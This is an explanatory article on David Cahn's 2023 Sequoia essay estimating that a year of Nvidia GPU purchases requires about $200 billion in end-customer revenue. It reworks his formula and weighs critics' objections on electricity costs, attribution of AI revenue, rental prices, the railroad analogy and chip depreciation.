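# David Cahn's "AI's $200B Question" (2023): the estimate, its assumptions and how it held up

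## What Cahn argued in September 2023, and why then

*AI’s $200B Question* is a short essay that David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published in September 2023. Cahn asked how much customers would have to pay for AI products to recoup the money spent on Nvidia's AI chips. He estimated roughly $200 billion for each year of chip purchases, and even with generous assumptions about companies' AI revenue, he could not account for at least $125 billion of it.

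### The chips, their buyers and some accounting terms

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first sold them for video games, where drawing a picture takes many small calculations at once, and AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. AI companies use GPUs for *training*, the up-front work of making a model out of data, and for *inference*, the work of running the finished model each time somebody uses it. By 2023 Nvidia had nearly the whole market, and the chip that AI companies wanted most was its H100, which cost around $30,000 to $35,000 according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely shared market survey from that August.

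Most startups that used the chips rented them from cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave that own data centers and sell computing power. On Nvidia's results call of 24 May 2023, finance chief Colette Kress divided the buyers into cloud providers, consumer internet companies such as Meta, and businesses in other industries, from car makers to telecom firms (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). Money could therefore change hands several times. A cloud provider pays Nvidia, a startup pays the cloud provider, and a lawyer or a student pays the startup for a subscription. The lawyer or student is the *end customer*, and Cahn wanted to know whether there would be enough such customers.

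*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is what a cloud provider spends on chips, buildings and power equipment, which last several years and which it hopes will earn back their cost in that time. *Total cost of ownership* is broader and covers buying, housing, powering and operating a machine for as long as it works. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports a gross margin of 70.1% for the quarter that ended on 30 July 2023, when the company took in $13.5 billion for goods that cost it about $4 billion to supply. For a firm selling an AI product, the direct cost is mainly computing, so a 50% gross margin means that half of what its customers pay is spent on computing. *Run-rate revenue* is revenue from the latest quarter or month scaled up to a full year. Investors like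 it for businesses that grow too fast for last year's total to mean much, but it assumes that the latest pace will hold.

### A record quarter in the middle of a shortage

Nvidia's data-center business, which sells GPUs and the networking gear that connects them, took in $4.28 billion in the quarter from February to April 2023. That was a record, but only 18% more than in the previous quarter. In May, Nvidia startled investors by forecasting total revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, up from $7.19 billion in the one just finished. Kress attributed the increase largely to demand for generative AI, which produces text and images.

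On 23 August, Nvidia reported actual revenue of $13.51 billion. Data-center revenue made up $10.32 billion of that, up 141% from the previous quarter and equivalent to about $41 billion a year. The company expected total revenue to rise again, to $16 billion, in the next quarter. Cahn credited the May forecast and the August result, which beat it, with speeding up an AI boom that was already a year old.

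Nvidia could have sold more GPUs if it had been able to make them. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023), in *Nvidia's Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, named Nvidia's inability to raise production as the main limit on building AI capacity. *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*, a mid-August New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald, described waiting lists at cloud providers of almost a year in some cases. Eric Jonas, who had left a job teaching computer science to start a drug discovery company, was calling in favors to get 64 GPUs for six hours at a time. Richer startups could buy GPUs, and Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion and planned to spend at least 95% of it on them.

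*Nvidia H100 GPUs* roughly estimates that buyers might want about 432,000 H100s in total, worth some $15 billion. On 28 September, AFP (2023) was still reporting that startups were struggling to get the chips. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* of June 2024, Cahn described late 2023 as the peak of the shortage.

Cahn wrote in the line under the title that "GPU capacity is getting overbuilt" when many of his readers could not get GPUs. The timing was odd, but a shortage shows only that buyers want more chips than Nvidia can make, and investors funded much of the buying. Inflection's $1.3 billion came from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. When a company like that spends its funds on GPUs, Nvidia books the revenue whether or not anyone pays for its product.

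The waiting lists were also an imperfect measure of demand, because the 432,000 figure counts some chips twice, once for the cloud provider and once for the company that would rent from it. Patel and colleagues already referred to a "current overinvestment cycle" in the same article that described the shortage.

### Ben Thompson's earlier warning

Ben Thompson had made much of the same argument a few weeks earlier in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. His late August 2023 article, *Nvidia On the Mountaintop*, compares Nvidia with Cisco, which sold routers during the dot-com boom and whose profits fell sharply when the boom ended.

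Thompson based his argument on the difference between training and inference. A startup using an ordinary cloud service pays more as people use its product more, so the cloud provider's revenue grows with the startup's customers. A startup training a model pays for months of computing before it has anything to sell, much as dot-com companies had to buy servers and routers before they had visitors. Thompson concluded that cloud revenue from training was far more likely to disappear if the startup failed to find a market. Training was also the part of AI where Nvidia was most dominant. Inference revenue would last better because it depends on use, but Thompson expected Nvidia to face its first real competition there.

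Thompson did not think any of this made Nvidia a second Cisco in the near term, because its software and its ability to make thousands of chips work as one gave it protection that Cisco had lacked. His doubt was about how much AI people would end up using, which Nvidia could not control. He imagined a time when the supply of GPUs far exceeded demand and the price of computing fell toward the price of electricity. That would hurt Nvidia's shares, but it would make new kinds of product possible and benefit everyone who built on the cheap chips.

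Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered a reason not to fear a glut. He said on the May call that the world's data centers, about $1 trillion worth of equipment, still ran almost entirely on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and that moving their work to GPUs would save a lot of money and energy. If so, surplus AI chips would have other uses. Stratechery was skeptical because companies seldom rewrite programs that already run.

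Cahn did not address Huang's point, though it is relevant to his estimate. He counted only revenue from AI products, so a GPU could pay for itself by doing ordinary computing more cheaply without adding to the revenue he counted.

### Cahn and Sequoia

Chang Jiashuai, who summarized the essay for the Chinese outlet Hard AI, dated it to 20 September 2023, four weeks after Nvidia's August results. Cahn later confirmed the month. He was already an experienced AI investor but had been at Sequoia for well under a year. Axios' *David Cahn leaves Coatue for Sequoia Capital* (2023) reported in February that Cahn, then 27, was leaving the investment firm Coatue, where he was a general partner and chief operating officer of the venture business. According to Sequoia Capital's profile *David Cahn*, he had led Coatue's investments in Runway, Hugging Face and Supabase, and had started investing in AI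 when many investors thought the market was too small.

Sequoia makes money when the startups it backs become valuable, and the essay is partly an advertisement to founders. Cahn described the missing revenue as a large opportunity for startups, added "We want to invest in these companies," and closed with an email address. Sequoia also stood to benefit if his forecast of cheaper computing came true, because many AI startups were spending a large part of their venture capital on GPUs and could do more with the same investment.

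Cahn's advice did not favor all of Sequoia's investments, though. He told founders to turn from infrastructure to products, and the firm had backed Hugging Face, a repository of open AI software that other developers build on, since 2022. Readers can redo the arithmetic whatever Cahn's motives, but the advice deserves more caution, because a founder who took it would be starting the sort of company that Sequoia was looking to fund.

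### The argument, step by step

Cahn began by acknowledging that Nvidia's results had given founders and investors hard evidence that AI could bring in billions of dollars of new revenue. Investors were funding AI companies at record valuations. But Nvidia's revenue showed only that companies wanted chips, not what they would do with them or whether anyone would pay for the result, so Cahn asked who "the customer's customer" was.

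Cahn took expected chip sales of $50 billion a year and doubled them twice, once for the cost of running the chips and once for the margin of the companies using them. The resulting $200 billion did not include any profit for the cloud providers.

Google, Microsoft and Meta had all reported higher spending on data centers, and Cahn expected Amazon, Oracle and others to add to it. He asked how much of this spending served existing end customers and how much anticipated future ones, but he had no direct measurement of the split. Instead, he listed what the big technology companies might earn from AI if things went very well, called the figures "dummy assumptions," and found the total at least $125 billion short of the revenue his estimate required. That shortfall is his only numerical evidence that some of the capacity was being built ahead of demand.

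The case that companies had overbuilt is weaker than it first looks. A shortfall in September 2023 shows only that the revenue had not yet appeared, and nobody expected all of it that early. To conclude that they had overbuilt, one also has to believe that the revenue would come too late, or at prices too low, for the buyers of the chips to recover what they spent.

Cahn relied on history for that. In earlier waves of technology, he wrote, companies had often built too much infrastructure and burned through their investors' money, which made it cheaper for others to develop new products. He expected the same in AI. He gave no worked historical example (his critics made the comparison with railroads), but he did explain how it would happen. The shortage of chips turns into a glut, which lowers the cost of running AI, and lower costs draw in more founders, who try more things. Cahn pointed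 to what the cloud had already done for software. A company once had to buy a rack of servers to build any application, and now it could rent computing for much less.

Cahn's advice to founders follows from this, because a startup had little to gain by supplying more computing if it was about to become plentiful. He thought that infrastructure was no longer the problem, that many companies were already developing foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build products), and that the software tools were pretty good. In his view, the industry lacked products that people would use every day and pay for.

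Within weeks of Cahn's essay, his Sequoia Capital colleagues Sonya Huang and Pat Grady published *Generative AI’s Act Two*, which quotes the essay and compares how often people return to different apps. On a typical day, the median generative AI app drew only 14% of its monthly users, compared with 60% to 65% for the best consumer companies and 85% for WhatsApp. Huge numbers of people were trying AI products without making a habit of them, a weakness one would expect if capacity was running ahead of paying demand.

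Yet Huang and Grady also wrote that end users' demand had exceeded the supply of GPUs, and that access to chips had become the limit on growth for many companies. This seems to conflict with Cahn's claim. Both could be true if much of the demand came from curious people who tried a chatbot for a month, since they could overload the servers without ever becoming paying customers. But a company that turned away paying users because it lacked chips would have been poor evidence of overbuilding, and Sequoia's own partners thought such companies existed.

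Cahn welcomed the building boom as good news in the long run and warned only that the short run "could get messy." He did not predict that AI would fail. In the 2024 sequel he was blunter about who would suffer, writing that AI would create a huge amount of economic value and that the harm, if his forecast came true, would fall mainly on investors. The combination still puzzled people in August 2024, when an interviewer for the podcast 20VC asked Cahn whether one could believe both that AI would change the world and that capex was too high.

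When a glut of computing pushes down prices, people who use AI get more for their money, but the owners of the chips earn less on what they spent. Cahn did not say in 2023 when this would happen or how much the owners stood to lose.

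## How $50 billion of chips became $200 billion of required revenue

Cahn's calculation takes two short paragraphs. In the first, he works out how much revenue a year's worth of chips has to bring in, and in the second, he subtracts what AI companies might plausibly earn.

### From chip sales to required revenue

Cahn started with $50 billion, the annual rate of GPU sales he expected Nvidia to reach by the end of 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*, Nvidia's data-center business took in $47.5 billion over the financial year, so the starting figure was about right.

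Cahn then assumed that for every $1 spent on a GPU, the buyer would spend roughly another $1 on the energy to run it in a data center, which brought the total to $100 billion.

Finally, the company using the GPU had to earn something too. Cahn's examples of such companies included Starbucks, Tesla and "a new startup," and he gave them a margin of 50%. With half of revenue going to computing, revenue has to be twice the costs. The $100 billion became $200 billion. (Adding 50% on top of the costs would have given only $150 billion, but that is a markup, and it leaves a margin of one third.)

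Cahn did not write a formula, but his steps amount to this:

R = G × k ÷ (1 − m)

- R is the required lifetime revenue, the total that end customers must pay over the working life of one year's GPUs.
- G is one year's spending on Nvidia GPUs.
- k is the total cost of ownership per dollar of chips.
- m is the margin, the share of its revenue that the company using the GPUs has left after paying for computing.

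With Cahn's numbers, R = 50 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200, in billions of dollars.

Cahn still used k = 2 in 2024 and 2026, but he changed what it covered. In 2023, the dollar added for each dollar spent on chips covered only energy. In the 2024 sequel, it also covered buildings and backup generators. In *AI’s $1.5T Question* (2026), a post on his own Substack, the doubling covers "total data center CapEx, including non-chip expenses," which, read literally, excludes running costs.

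The broader versions are easier to defend because energy is a small part of the total cost. Van Berkel (2026) estimates in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that energy for a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $0.6 billion a year, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion to build it.

Figures for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, allow a rough check on the whole of k. The research group Epoch AI estimates a typical construction cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, including chips. Five years of running costs at van Berkel's $0.9 billion a year add $4.5 billion. Nvidia's share is roughly $25 billion per gigawatt, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Dividing the $48.5 billion total by $25 billion gives a k of about 1.9. The sources may not define a gigawatt in the same way. Van Berkel's breakdown also gives computing hardware a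 smaller share of the construction cost, which would push k above 2. Cahn's multiplier looks reasonable as a total, despite the apparent problems with his 2023 explanation of it.

### The revenue Cahn assumed

Against the $200 billion, Cahn set a list of what AI might earn for eleven companies.

| Company | Assumed AI revenue per year | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT | $1 billion | A press report of its current revenue |
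| Microsoft | $10 billion | The company's own expectation |
| Google, Meta, Apple | $10 billion each | Cahn's assumption |
| Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X, Tesla | $5 billion each | Cahn's placeholder |
| Total | $71 billion | |

Subtracting $71 billion from $200 billion leaves $129 billion, which Cahn stated as "$125B+." He never printed the $71 billion total, so some readers subtracted $125 billion from $200 billion and got $75 billion, a figure that appears in some summaries of the essay.

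Only OpenAI's $1 billion was existing revenue. Microsoft's $10 billion was a forecast, and the remaining $60 billion was Cahn's own guess, which he made generous so that nobody could blame the gap on a low revenue estimate. Counting only OpenAI's actual revenue would have made the gap $199 billion.

The list is incomplete. Cahn expected Amazon to become an important buyer of AI infrastructure but gave it no AI revenue, and he left out every startup except OpenAI. Assuming $10 billion in AI revenue for Amazon would have cut the gap only to $119 billion.

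### Lifetime revenue and yearly revenue

More seriously, the subtraction takes $71 billion of annual revenue from $200 billion of revenue over the whole life of the chips. Cahn's 2024 sequel confirms that the $71 billion is annual, since it describes the $10 billion figures as what each company would generate "annually."

If GPUs earn money for five years, one year's chips must bring in $40 billion a year to reach $200 billion. Cahn assumed that the companies on his list would earn $71 billion a year, which would cover a single year's purchases with $31 billion a year to spare.

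Whether one year's chips bring in the required $200 billion depends on how long they keep earning. At Cahn's $71 billion a year, reaching that total would take about 2.8 years. The large cloud providers write off their servers over six years, and SiliconANGLE (2025) expected faster product cycles to shorten that to about five. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), argues that one to three years is more realistic.

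The gap appears when companies buy another $50 billion of chips every year, because each new batch requires $40 billion of revenue a year on top of what the older batches still require. The table below illustrates this using Cahn's figures, but it is not in his essay. It assumes that each batch lasts five years, that its revenue is spread evenly over those years, and that neither chip purchases nor AI revenue grows.

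| Year | Required revenue if companies buy chips only in year 1 | Required revenue if they buy $50 billion of chips every year | Assumed AI revenue | Gap with yearly purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $71 billion | None ($31 billion surplus) |
| 2 | $40 billion | $80 billion | $71 billion | $9 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $120 billion | $71 billion | $49 billion |
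| 4 | $40 billion | $160 billion | $71 billion | $89 billion |
| 5 | $40 billion | $200 billion | $71 billion | $129 billion |
| 6 | $0 | $200 billion | $71 billion | $129 billion |

From the fifth year on, five batches are in service at once and together need $200 billion of revenue a year, the same amount each batch needs over its lifetime. The two figures would match for any lifespan. If chips lasted three years, each batch would need $67 billion a year and the total for three batches would reach $200 billion in year 3, so the gap would arrive sooner but be no larger.

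Cahn's comparison therefore works if spending continues at the same level for years, and his description of a hole "for each year of CapEx at today's levels" allows for that. But he did not explain this, and a reader could easily take the $125 billion as a shortfall that existed in September 2023. On the table's assumptions, with 2024 as the first year, the gap would reach $125 billion in 2028.

Spreading the required revenue evenly, at $40 billion a year, probably understates how much the chips' owners need early on, because a GPU earns most before better models undercut it. Growth in AI revenue would have the opposite effect, and the table holds that revenue at $71 billion only because Cahn did.

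Journalists soon confused lifetime revenue with annual revenue. When Cahn updated his estimate in 2024, Tom's Hardware reported the result as the amount AI companies had to earn "per year." TechSpot correctly described the 2023 figure as lifetime revenue but called the 2024 figure annual. In his 2026 post, Cahn explained that the formula gives the lifetime revenue required for a single year of capex, and that the requirement for the whole buildout is the sum of those yearly results.

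The requirements can be added up in that way, but adding up the gaps overstates the shortfall. Five years of purchases at the 2023 rate would need $1,000 billion in lifetime revenue, and five of Cahn's holes add up to a shortfall of $645 billion. But the last of those chips would still be running in year 9, and nine years of revenue at $71 billion a year comes to $639 billion, so the real shortfall would be $361 billion. Cahn's method subtracts only one year of revenue for each year of purchases, so it leaves out what the chips earn after the purchases stop.

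### How much the two multipliers matter

Cahn's doublings are round numbers, and one could reasonably choose other multipliers. The next table, again an illustration that is not from Cahn, keeps chip sales at $50 billion and varies k and m. The figure in brackets is the gap after subtracting $71 billion, assuming purchases repeat every year.

| Total cost per dollar of chips (k) | Margin of 30% | Margin of 50% | Margin of 70% |
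|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $86 billion ($15 billion) | $120 billion ($49 billion) | $200 billion ($129 billion) |
| 1.5 | $107 billion ($36 billion) | $150 billion ($79 billion) | $250 billion ($179 billion) |
| 2.0 | $143 billion ($72 billion) | $200 billion ($129 billion) | $333 billion ($262 billion) |

A k of 1.2 covers the hardware and its electricity but very little else. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture firm a16z, put electricity at about 15 cents per dollar of hardware over five years, according to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*. A k of 1.5 is close to Epoch AI's breakdown of construction costs, where computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion total, but it leaves out running costs.

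Cahn's assumed margins can also be compared with those of real companies. PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%. Anthropic told investors it expected its gross margin to rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

If companies buy chips every year, every cell of the table shows a gap, ranging from $15 billion to $262 billion. If they buy chips for only one year and the required revenue is spread over five, no cell shows a gap, since even the largest requirement, $333 billion, comes to $67 billion a year, just under the $71 billion that Cahn assumed. Whether a gap exists depends much more on how long the spending continues than on the two multipliers, which mainly affect its size.

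Gross margin is also a slightly wrong measure here, because it usually counts only the computing that serves customers, while Cahn's $50 billion includes the GPUs that companies use to train models. His formula needs the margin left after *all* computing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, has figures closer to that margin. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its computing and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the expense includes more than serving customers, but this broader coverage makes the ratio a better match for Cahn's second doubling. These figures suggest that his multiplier of 2 was a good guess for a leading AI company three years later, though two quarters from one company are weak evidence.

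The formula can mislead because a lower margin reduces the required revenue, even when the margin is too low to sustain a business. The Information reported that the AI coding startup Cursor had a gross margin of *minus* 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, so it spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar its customers paid. If every user of GPUs had that margin, R would fall to $81 billion, less than the $100 billion cost of the computing, and investors would be paying the difference. The lower figures in the left-hand column of the table are therefore reassuring only if companies can survive on a 30% margin.

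### What the formula leaves out

Cahn acknowledged that the requirement would be higher if the cloud providers earned a profit. If a provider with $100 billion of costs keeps 30% of what it charges as profit, it must charge the companies renting the chips $143 billion, and those companies need $286 billion from their customers.

Actual rents have sometimes been far above cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that a year's rent for a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs, at on-demand prices, exceeds the full capital cost plus a year's running costs. On-demand prices are what customers pay without a long contract. A cloud provider could not count on them for five years, but they show how much of its customers' money it can keep rather than pass on to Nvidia.

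In his 2026 post, Cahn instead spreads the 50% margin over the cloud provider and the company selling the AI product, which keeps the total multiplier at 2 but leaves less for each. If the provider again keeps 30%, the product company's margin is only about 29%.

The cost of capital also raises the required revenue, because investors want back more than they put in. Suppose companies spend the whole $100 billion at the start and their investors want 10% a year. The companies then need $26.4 billion a year for five years, or $132 billion in all, which raises required revenue from $200 billion to $264 billion. This is an upper estimate because owners pay for electricity as they go, but most of the money is spent early. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) estimates that recovering the capital, including financing, makes up 87% of the cost of inference over four years.

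The same paper points out that a GPU's capital cost is the same however much it is used, and that an hour nobody buys can't be sold later. Cahn's formula has no term for idle chips. Idle time hardly changes the total that customers must pay, but it raises the amount each sold hour must earn.

Cahn's formula partly accounts for salaries and research, because companies pay for them out of the 50% margin. A company can have that margin and still make no profit if these costs reach half of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $7.1 billion of its $17 billion revenue left after computing and infrastructure, which did not cover its other costs. Its total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching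 employees' donations contributed to the loss. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic spent $34.5 billion and earned $33.2 billion, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported.

Including chips from other makers would also raise the requirement. Cahn counted only Nvidia's sales, although Google trains and runs models on its own processors, called TPUs. His revenue list credits Google with $10 billion from AI, whichever chips produced it. He therefore compared revenue from some non-Nvidia chips with the cost of Nvidia's alone, which makes the gap look smaller than it was. In 2026, Cahn acknowledged that the method does not fully account for TPUs, other custom chips or the rising price of memory, and he expected the error to grow.

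The remaining omission, GPUs that pay for themselves without producing AI revenue, would lower the estimate instead of raising it. Meta can use GPUs to choose which ads to show, and the benefit appears as advertising revenue. Cahn's critics soon pressed this point. Other companies use AI to do existing work more cheaply. A business that spends $100 on computing for its own staff breaks even once it has saved $100, because it isn't selling anything on which it needs to earn a margin. The second doubling therefore doesn't apply to chips used in this way, and $50 billion of them would have to produce $100 billion in savings instead of $200 billion in revenue. The essay doesn't estimate how many GPUs went to such uses.

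## The first replies and Cahn's answers, 2023 to 2024

Guido Appenzeller of Andreessen Horowitz, a rival of Sequoia, answered Cahn in a Twitter thread. According to Ben's Bites, he denied there was any hole in AI investment. He thought Cahn had badly misjudged the cost of electricity, looked for AI revenue in the wrong place and underestimated how far AI would spread. He also accused Cahn of confusing financial metrics, which fits the fact that Cahn subtracted one year's revenue from the revenue needed over the GPUs' lifetime.

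### What electricity costs

Appenzeller put electricity at 15 cents over five years for each dollar of hardware, against Cahn's full dollar.

The specifications of one server are enough to check this. The DGX H100, which holds eight H100 chips, draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to Nvidia. In *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, Patel and Nishball (2023) estimate that cooling and power delivery add around 25% to a server's power use in the newest data centers for GPU clouds and 40% or more in most rented space. American industrial customers paid an average of 8.04 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and commercial customers paid 12.59 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *2023 Total Electric Industry- Average Retail Price (cents/kWh)*. The table below assumes that the server runs at its maximum draw for five years and that each chip costs $30,000, the low end of the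 2023 price range.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Server's power draw | 10.2 kW | 10.2 kW |
| Overhead for cooling and power delivery | 25% | 40% |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 8.04 cents | 12.59 cents |
| Electricity over five years | $45,000 | $79,000 |
| Eight H100s | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Electricity per dollar of chips | 19 cents | 33 cents |

Both cases are too high, because no server runs at maximum power for five years. At an average of 80% of the maximum draw, the low case comes to Appenzeller's 15 cents. Electricity would cost as much as the chips at 43 cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than households paid in Hawaii, the most expensive state.

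In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues reached a similar result by studying actual training runs. On average, chips made up 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, and energy made up about a tenth, which is a little over 20 cents of energy per dollar of chips.

Appenzeller was clearly right about electricity, but a data center has many other costs, and Cahn's answer was about those.

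### Page 14 of Nvidia's presentation

Cahn replied in a footnote to his June 2024 sequel for Sequoia Capital that he had "summarized" all of a data center's non-GPU costs as energy, and that Nvidia had reached "the exact same metric" in a presentation published a few days after his original essay. This is a generous reading of the original, which mentioned only energy, but the number could still be correct even though it was badly labeled.

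Nvidia's *Investor Presentation* (2023, p. 14) estimates that a cluster of 16,000 GPUs costs about $1 billion over four years. The estimate covers GPU computing, networking, and building and operating the data center, but Nvidia doesn't give an amount for each. At a market price of roughly $30,000 each, 16,000 H100s would cost $480 million. In the same presentation, Nvidia prices two servers with a total of 16 H100s at $400,000, or $25,000 per GPU, which would lower the cost to $400 million. Either way, other costs make up at least half of the $1 billion, so the slide supports Cahn's doubling.

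It does not support his original sentence. In the low case above, electricity for the whole cluster would cost about $72 million over four years, roughly 7% of the $1 billion.

Cahn's method may also count networking twice. Nvidia's data-center business sells networking equipment, CPUs and software as well as GPUs. In 2024 Cahn described his starting point as Nvidia's forecast revenue, with no deduction for the non-GPU products. Networking would then be included in the $50 billion and again in the equal amount he added for non-GPU costs.

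Nvidia's later sales figures give a rough idea of the size of the error. In the quarter it reported in May 2026, the company sold $60 billion of data-center computing and $15 billion of networking, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If the same ratio held for the cluster on page 14, $500 million of GPUs would come with $125 million of Nvidia networking. Nvidia would receive $625 million of the $1 billion, so Cahn should multiply its sales by 1.6 instead of 2, and the required revenue would be $160 billion. The ratio may have been different in 2023. If "GPU computing" on the slide includes server parts that other companies make, Nvidia's share of the $1 billion would be smaller, which is an error in the other direction. Cottier and colleagues attribute 29% of hardware and energy costs to the parts of a server other than the AI chips, including the seller's markup.

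### What Nvidia's rental income implies

Cahn used only the cost side of the slide. Nvidia also listed a "rental opportunity" of about $2.5 billion over four years, at $4 per GPU-hour, to show investors how profitable a cluster could be for its owner. The companies renting the cluster would pay that $2.5 billion, and to keep a 50% margin they would need $5 billion from their own customers. If the GPUs cost $500 million, the required revenue is ten times their price, whereas Cahn multiplied by four. At ten times, $50 billion of chips would require $500 billion in revenue.

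Nvidia's $2.5 billion is a little high even on the company's own assumptions. Renting out all 16,000 GPUs for every hour of the four years at $4 per GPU-hour would bring in $2.24 billion. The next table shows what different rents would require, assuming the GPUs cost $500 million and are never idle.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Rent over four years | Revenue needed by the companies renting | Multiple of GPU cost |
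|---|---|---|---|
| $4, with Nvidia's printed total | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | 10 |
| $4, recalculated | $2.24 billion | $4.5 billion | 9 |
| $2 | $1.12 billion | $2.24 billion | 4.5 |
| $1.78 | $1 billion | $2 billion | 4 |

Cahn's multiple of four therefore applies to a market where rent just covers the cost of the cluster and the cloud provider makes no profit. He had said in 2023 that he was leaving out the providers' profit, but the slide shows how much that omission could matter. Leaving it out also makes his estimate fit a glut better than the shortage in which he wrote. Cheah wrote in *$2 H100s* that by August 2024 customers could find small amounts of H100 time for $1 to $2 an hour.

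Nvidia repeated the argument in May 2024, when it told investors on its *NVDA Q1 2025 Earnings Call* that cloud providers had an opportunity to earn $5 in rent over four years for every $1 they spent on its equipment. This matches the page 14 claim if Nvidia's equipment makes up half of the cost. Tunguz (2024) quoted the statement and treated the opportunity as a return that GPUs already produced. The argument doesn't answer Cahn's question, which was who the customer's customer was. A high rent makes that question harder to answer, because the companies paying it need more revenue.

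### AI revenue inside other products

Appenzeller's objection about attribution is stronger than the one about electricity. He noted that the world spends more than $200 billion a year on networking equipment. If that figure were multiplied by four, as Cahn did with GPU sales, the spending would require $800 billion of "networking software" revenue, and no such market exists. Companies like Google use networks to sell advertising, so the return appears as advertising revenue. Appenzeller expected AI to become part of every product that contains software, which would make its revenue just as hard to separate from other revenue.

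Nvidia was already describing its market this way. In the October 2023 presentation, it listed search engines and social media among the main uses of AI, because better recommendations let them show people more relevant content and ads. It put digital advertising at $700 billion a year. In May 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still named the move of search, advertising and recommendation systems from CPUs to GPUs as one of two main reasons for the building boom. The other was products built around AI.

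Cahn's list allows for little such income. The $10 billion he attributed to Google was for AI products "such as Duet and Bard," its office assistant and chatbot.

Even if AI revenue is hard to see, closing Cahn's $129 billion gap from advertising alone would require AI to increase the whole $700 billion market by 18%. That increase would have to come on top of what the companies would have earned anyway. Google may have to buy GPUs just to keep its existing advertisers, since a competitor with better recommendations could take them. The purchase could make sense for Google without adding to the industry's revenue. The networking example has a similar weakness, because networks were worth building overall but that did not protect Cisco's profits.

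Appenzeller also compared the $50 billion of GPU sales with worldwide IT spending of about $5 trillion, of which it is 1%. The fairer comparison is with the $200 billion that customers would have to pay, which is 4%. AI could plausibly add 4% to world spending on computers, software and telecoms over several years, which is a good reason to think the gap could eventually be filled. But the size of IT budgets doesn't show when customers would pay for AI, and the chips lose value in the meantime.

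### Railroads

Other critics told Cahn that buying GPUs was like building railroads. They argued that once the track was there, the trains would come, followed by farms, malls and amusement parks. Cahn mostly agreed in the sequel, since his 2023 essay had made a similar argument. But he disputed that the people who paid for the track would get their money back, and he gave three reasons to think GPU owners would do worse than railroad owners.

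One difference, Cahn argued, was that owners of GPU data centers have less pricing power than owners of railroads. Only so many tracks fit between San Francisco and Los Angeles, so their owners can charge well above cost. An hour of GPU time is much the same from any supplier, and new suppliers kept arriving. Without a monopoly or a small group of dominant firms, he argued, prices in a business with high fixed costs and low running costs nearly always fall to the running costs, as they do for airlines.

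There was good evidence that entry was easy. Patel and Nishball had seen funding proposals from more than a dozen new GPU clouds and thought that capital was the only real barrier. By their figures, an H100 server cost a cloud provider $7,025 a month in capital and $1,871 in hosting, or about $1.52 per GPU-hour, of which hosting was only 32 cents. If Cahn were completely right, a provider would have to charge 32 cents and would recover nothing of what it paid for the server.

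Rents fell a long way in 2024 but stayed well above that. Cheah also expected large clusters with fast networking to keep renting at higher prices, because customers training big models had few alternatives. Companies that use their GPUs for their own products, as Meta does, depend less on the hourly rental price. Cahn was right about the direction of rents, at least until late 2024, but the comparison with airlines exaggerates how far competition had pushed them down.

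Cahn's next answer was that railroads had also lost investors a great deal of money. He cited *Engines That Move Markets*, a textbook on technology investing, for the lesson that many people lose heavily in speculative waves. This is fair as history but hard to reconcile with his point about pricing power. If railroad owners could charge monopoly prices and still lost fortunes, the lack of that power cannot be the main reason GPUs are a worse investment. A general lesson about booms also doesn't identify who will lose in this one.

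Cheah, whose company rents cheap GPUs to run AI models for others, was more specific. During the shortage, startups had signed three- to five-year contracts at more than $4 an hour, typically paying at least half up front. Many later found it cheaper to adapt a freely available model than to train their own, and resold the computing time they no longer needed. This lowered the rent that anyone who had bought chips late could charge. Cheah calculated that the owner of a new H100 would lose money over five years if the rent was below $1.65 an hour, even if the chip was always in use. So some investors were at risk in the way Cahn described. The largest buyers were safer because they had other businesses to absorb a loss. One of them was Microsoft, which Cahn thought had provided about 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter.

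Cahn's best answer was that GPUs lose value quickly. Railroad track laid ten years early is still useful when the traffic arrives, but a GPU may not be. Nvidia had announced that its next chip, the B100, would offer 2.5 times the performance of the H100 for 25% more money, or twice the performance per dollar. A buyer who cared only about performance would then pay at most half the original price for an H100. Cottier and colleagues, who estimated depreciation from the past rate of improvement in GPUs, assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year, which implies about 28% after four. If that is right, demand has to arrive within a few years, so the critics can't rely on the railroad comparison.

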